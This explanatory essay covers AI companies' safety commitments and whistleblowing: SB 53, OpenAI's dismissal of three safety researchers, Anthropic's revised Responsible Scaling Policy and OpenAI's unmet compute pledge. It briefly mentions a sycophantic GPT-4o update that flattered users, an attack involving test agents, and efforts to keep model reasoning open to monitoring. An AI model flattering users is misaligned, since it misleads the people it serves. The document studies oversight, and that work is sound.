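Employees can compare a laboratory's promises with its decisions, but they may suffer for doing so publicly. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, and eleven had worked at OpenAI.

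The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

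The letter gives the opinions of thirteen people with inside knowledge, and it can't show what most of their colleagues thought. Weeks earlier, Sam Altman had apologised over one of the issues they complained about. OpenAI's exit papers had included a provision that could have taken vested shares from departing employees who didn't agree to avoid criticising the company. He said OpenAI had never used it, but an employee with shares worth several years' salary could reasonably have kept quiet anyway.

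California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, addresses part of the letter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the state trusts AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Those checks will depend partly on employees, because a regulator can't easily spot a risk that a company has left out of its reports.

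As passed, SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for AI developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports and share them with their directors at least once a quarter.

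The protection has three limits. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices the same danger may have to rely on other laws. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, which excludes most of the harms in this field, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. And the employee must report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company, rather than to a journalist or outside evaluator.

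### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The last limit became important around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Neither side disputes the dismissals, but they give different reasons for them.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It had given much the same reason in the first reports, including CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI didn't specify what information was involved or what harm had followed.

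Korbak said OpenAI's reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, they said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

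*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) is an opinion article whose three authors include people who help AI whistleblowers. It gives Wang's account of accidentally opening an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible, and reporting this within minutes. It also points out that Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea less than three weeks before the dismissals. The writers take a side in the dispute, but the contrast between Altman's statement and the dismissals doesn't depend on their opinion.

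Both explanations are plausible. A laboratory has to keep some information secret, such as the details of an unfixed security flaw, and a safety researcher can break a sensible rule for good reasons. But a company could also enforce a vague rule selectively against people it found inconvenient. OpenAI could support its account by showing that it had dismissed other employees for similar disclosures unrelated to safety. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had warned the three or told them clearly what METR could see.

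The effect on other employees depends only partly on the answer. Someone who now thinks they could lose their job for speaking frankly with an evaluator has a new reason to avoid it, however much they care about preventing harm. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators.

### Anthropic's revised promise

The main dispute at Anthropic concerns a promise that the company openly changed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how it manages catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. Like a launch review, this commitment could stop a product, but it could also stop training.

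Anthropic (2026) says the rule changed what its staff did. In a post explaining the revision, the company says it intended the policy as an "internal forcing function" to make safeguards a requirement for launching models. To comply, it says, staff developed increasingly accurate filters for content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. This is the company's judgement of its own policy, but it fits the theory that binding rules can work where rewards for preventing harm are weak.

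The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

| Issue | Old text (version 2.2) | New text (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay only in some situations, which depend on competitors |
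| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | No special rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | No special rule | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Protecting the most advanced models from theft by states | Required of Anthropic | Recommended for the industry |
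| Reporting overall risk | No regular report of this kind | A Risk Report every three to six months |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that a footnote in the old version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. The new version made this condition much more prominent. It also lowered the default level of safeguards, since Anthropic now adds the strongest ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

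Anthropic gave up the promise mainly because of what it expected competitors to do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that governments have been slow to act, that one company may be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. However, Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and the others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

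Another reason concerns Anthropic's own incentives. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy attached very burdensome consequences to declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. The hiring team had the same temptation when its tool scored 0.74 but needed 0.80. Anthropic says that it added the safeguards in uncertain cases. Its preferred remedy was to weaken the consequences, but it could have kept the rule and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold, although it says few organisations are equipped for such work.

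Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the old policy bound the company. In the post's discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said people had made career decisions based on it. A defender of the change replied that they had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. These comments are recollections and opinions, but Karnofsky's concession lends some support to the critics' main complaint.

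Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw an early draft. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk aren't keeping up with AI's capabilities. There was a similar dispute before the February revision. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting a requirement in the original policy.

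Williams and Freund at first had a rather negative view of the revision but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise that a company won't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure.

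In the new policy, Anthropic also promises to protect employees who report violations, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The second promise is close to what the 2024 letter asked for. An outside reviewer will check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, it could detect decoupling but not a gap between means and ends.

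### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's best-known promise about safety resources was much easier to measure. In July 2023 it created a team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. This is a form of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

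The last three words made the promise smaller than many people assumed. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, its promise covered 20 of them, however much it bought later. If its total later grew to 400 units, those 20 would be 5% of it.

Even so, the team doesn't seem to have received its share. In May 2024 both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never fulfilled the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike's account is first-hand, but he had just resigned over the company's priorities. Fortune's report is stronger evidence because it draws on several people's accounts, but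 OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle the matter.

Anthropic published the old and new texts of its promise and defended the change, which let critics examine its reasons. OpenAI announced its promise prominently but gave the public no way to track whether the company kept it. Publishing how much computing power the team used each quarter would have been enough. That figure would have measured resources rather than safety, but staff could have cited it when managers refused their requests.

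### Anthropic's culture after its stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, nine months after it changed its policy. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic began in 2021 as a small group of researchers worried about AI safety and now has more than 5,000 employees. Five people, most of them unnamed former staff, can't establish what thousands of other employees think, but their account fits what usually happens when a company hires quickly.

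Some former allies are much harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. They object partly to building advanced AI at all, and changing performance reviews would not address that. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

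Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered similar criticism in October by listing decisions that had cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz adds strict filters on biology and support for SB 53. He accepts that such decisions had substantial costs, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Amodei also admitted that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including the letter to Congress.

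A list of costly decisions is better evidence of a company's priorities than a statement of values. But Amodei chose his examples, just as the critics chose theirs, and neither list includes decisions that outsiders never heard about. The lists also provide little evidence about ordinary employees' incentives. Reports on the founders' pay mention no safety target, and the listing has given many staff shares whose price they can see change every day.

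### Internal incentives or competition?

Bonta blames OpenAI's conduct on its culture, while Anthropic blames competitors for the limits of its promise. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company can change its own reviews, budgets and launch rules, which would fix the problem if internal incentives are the main cause. But if the main cause is competition, a company that makes these changes may lose customers to one that doesn't, and only a rule for the whole industry will help.

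The two explanations also overlap. In the two-task model, competition makes an early launch more valuable to the company, which gives it a reason to pay staff more for shipping. Employees would experience this as pressure from a manager, even if a rival's product caused it. Testimony that a laboratory rewards speed is therefore consistent with both explanations.

Competition explains Anthropic's policy change fairly well. The company promised to delay if it had a clear lead or if its competitors were equally careful, as one would expect of a company that mainly feared falling behind. But Anthropic will usually judge for itself whether those conditions apply, so the promise does little to constrain it. The company also had a large financial interest in not delaying. One critic on LessWrong complained that other commenters had ignored how much Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through his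 marriage to one of them, stood to gain from a stock market listing.

Competition is a weaker explanation for some of OpenAI's conduct. Watching test agents closely enough to notice a two-day attack shouldn't delay a launch by much, and reporting an incident after it is over takes no time away from development. Yet Koch describes at least one incident that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman admitted that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". When OpenAI made its computing promise in 2023, it was widely seen as the leader in the field, so it had more room to keep the promise than a company trying to catch up. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is further evidence against this explanation, because OpenAI had a safer option and chose the version that its users preferred. However, a leading company may feel as much competitive pressure as its rivals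 because it fears losing its position.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that a company with shareholders and strong rivals can stop releasing models, at least for a while. It is a smaller sacrifice than a pause in training, because Anthropic can go on developing models and using them itself. The reason Anthropic gives for ending the pause will help show whether competition outweighs safety in its decisions. Competition will look like the stronger force if Anthropic resumes releases soon after a competitor's launch, with the safeguards unfinished. If it waits while competitors pull ahead, its earlier argument that stopping alone would do a company too much harm will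 look weaker.

Internal records could show more precisely whether competition or internal incentives explain managers' decisions. Each laboratory knows when its safety staff asked for computing power, more testing or a delay, and what managers decided. If refusals cluster in the weeks after a rival's release, competition is probably driving them. If refusals are just as common when the company is well ahead, or depend mainly on which manager has a launch target, internal incentives are the better explanation. Bonta's lawsuit might make some of these records public.

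Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for its safety goals, and require its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. They consider such promises relatively inexpensive, so a company that refuses to make them can't easily blame pressure from competitors.
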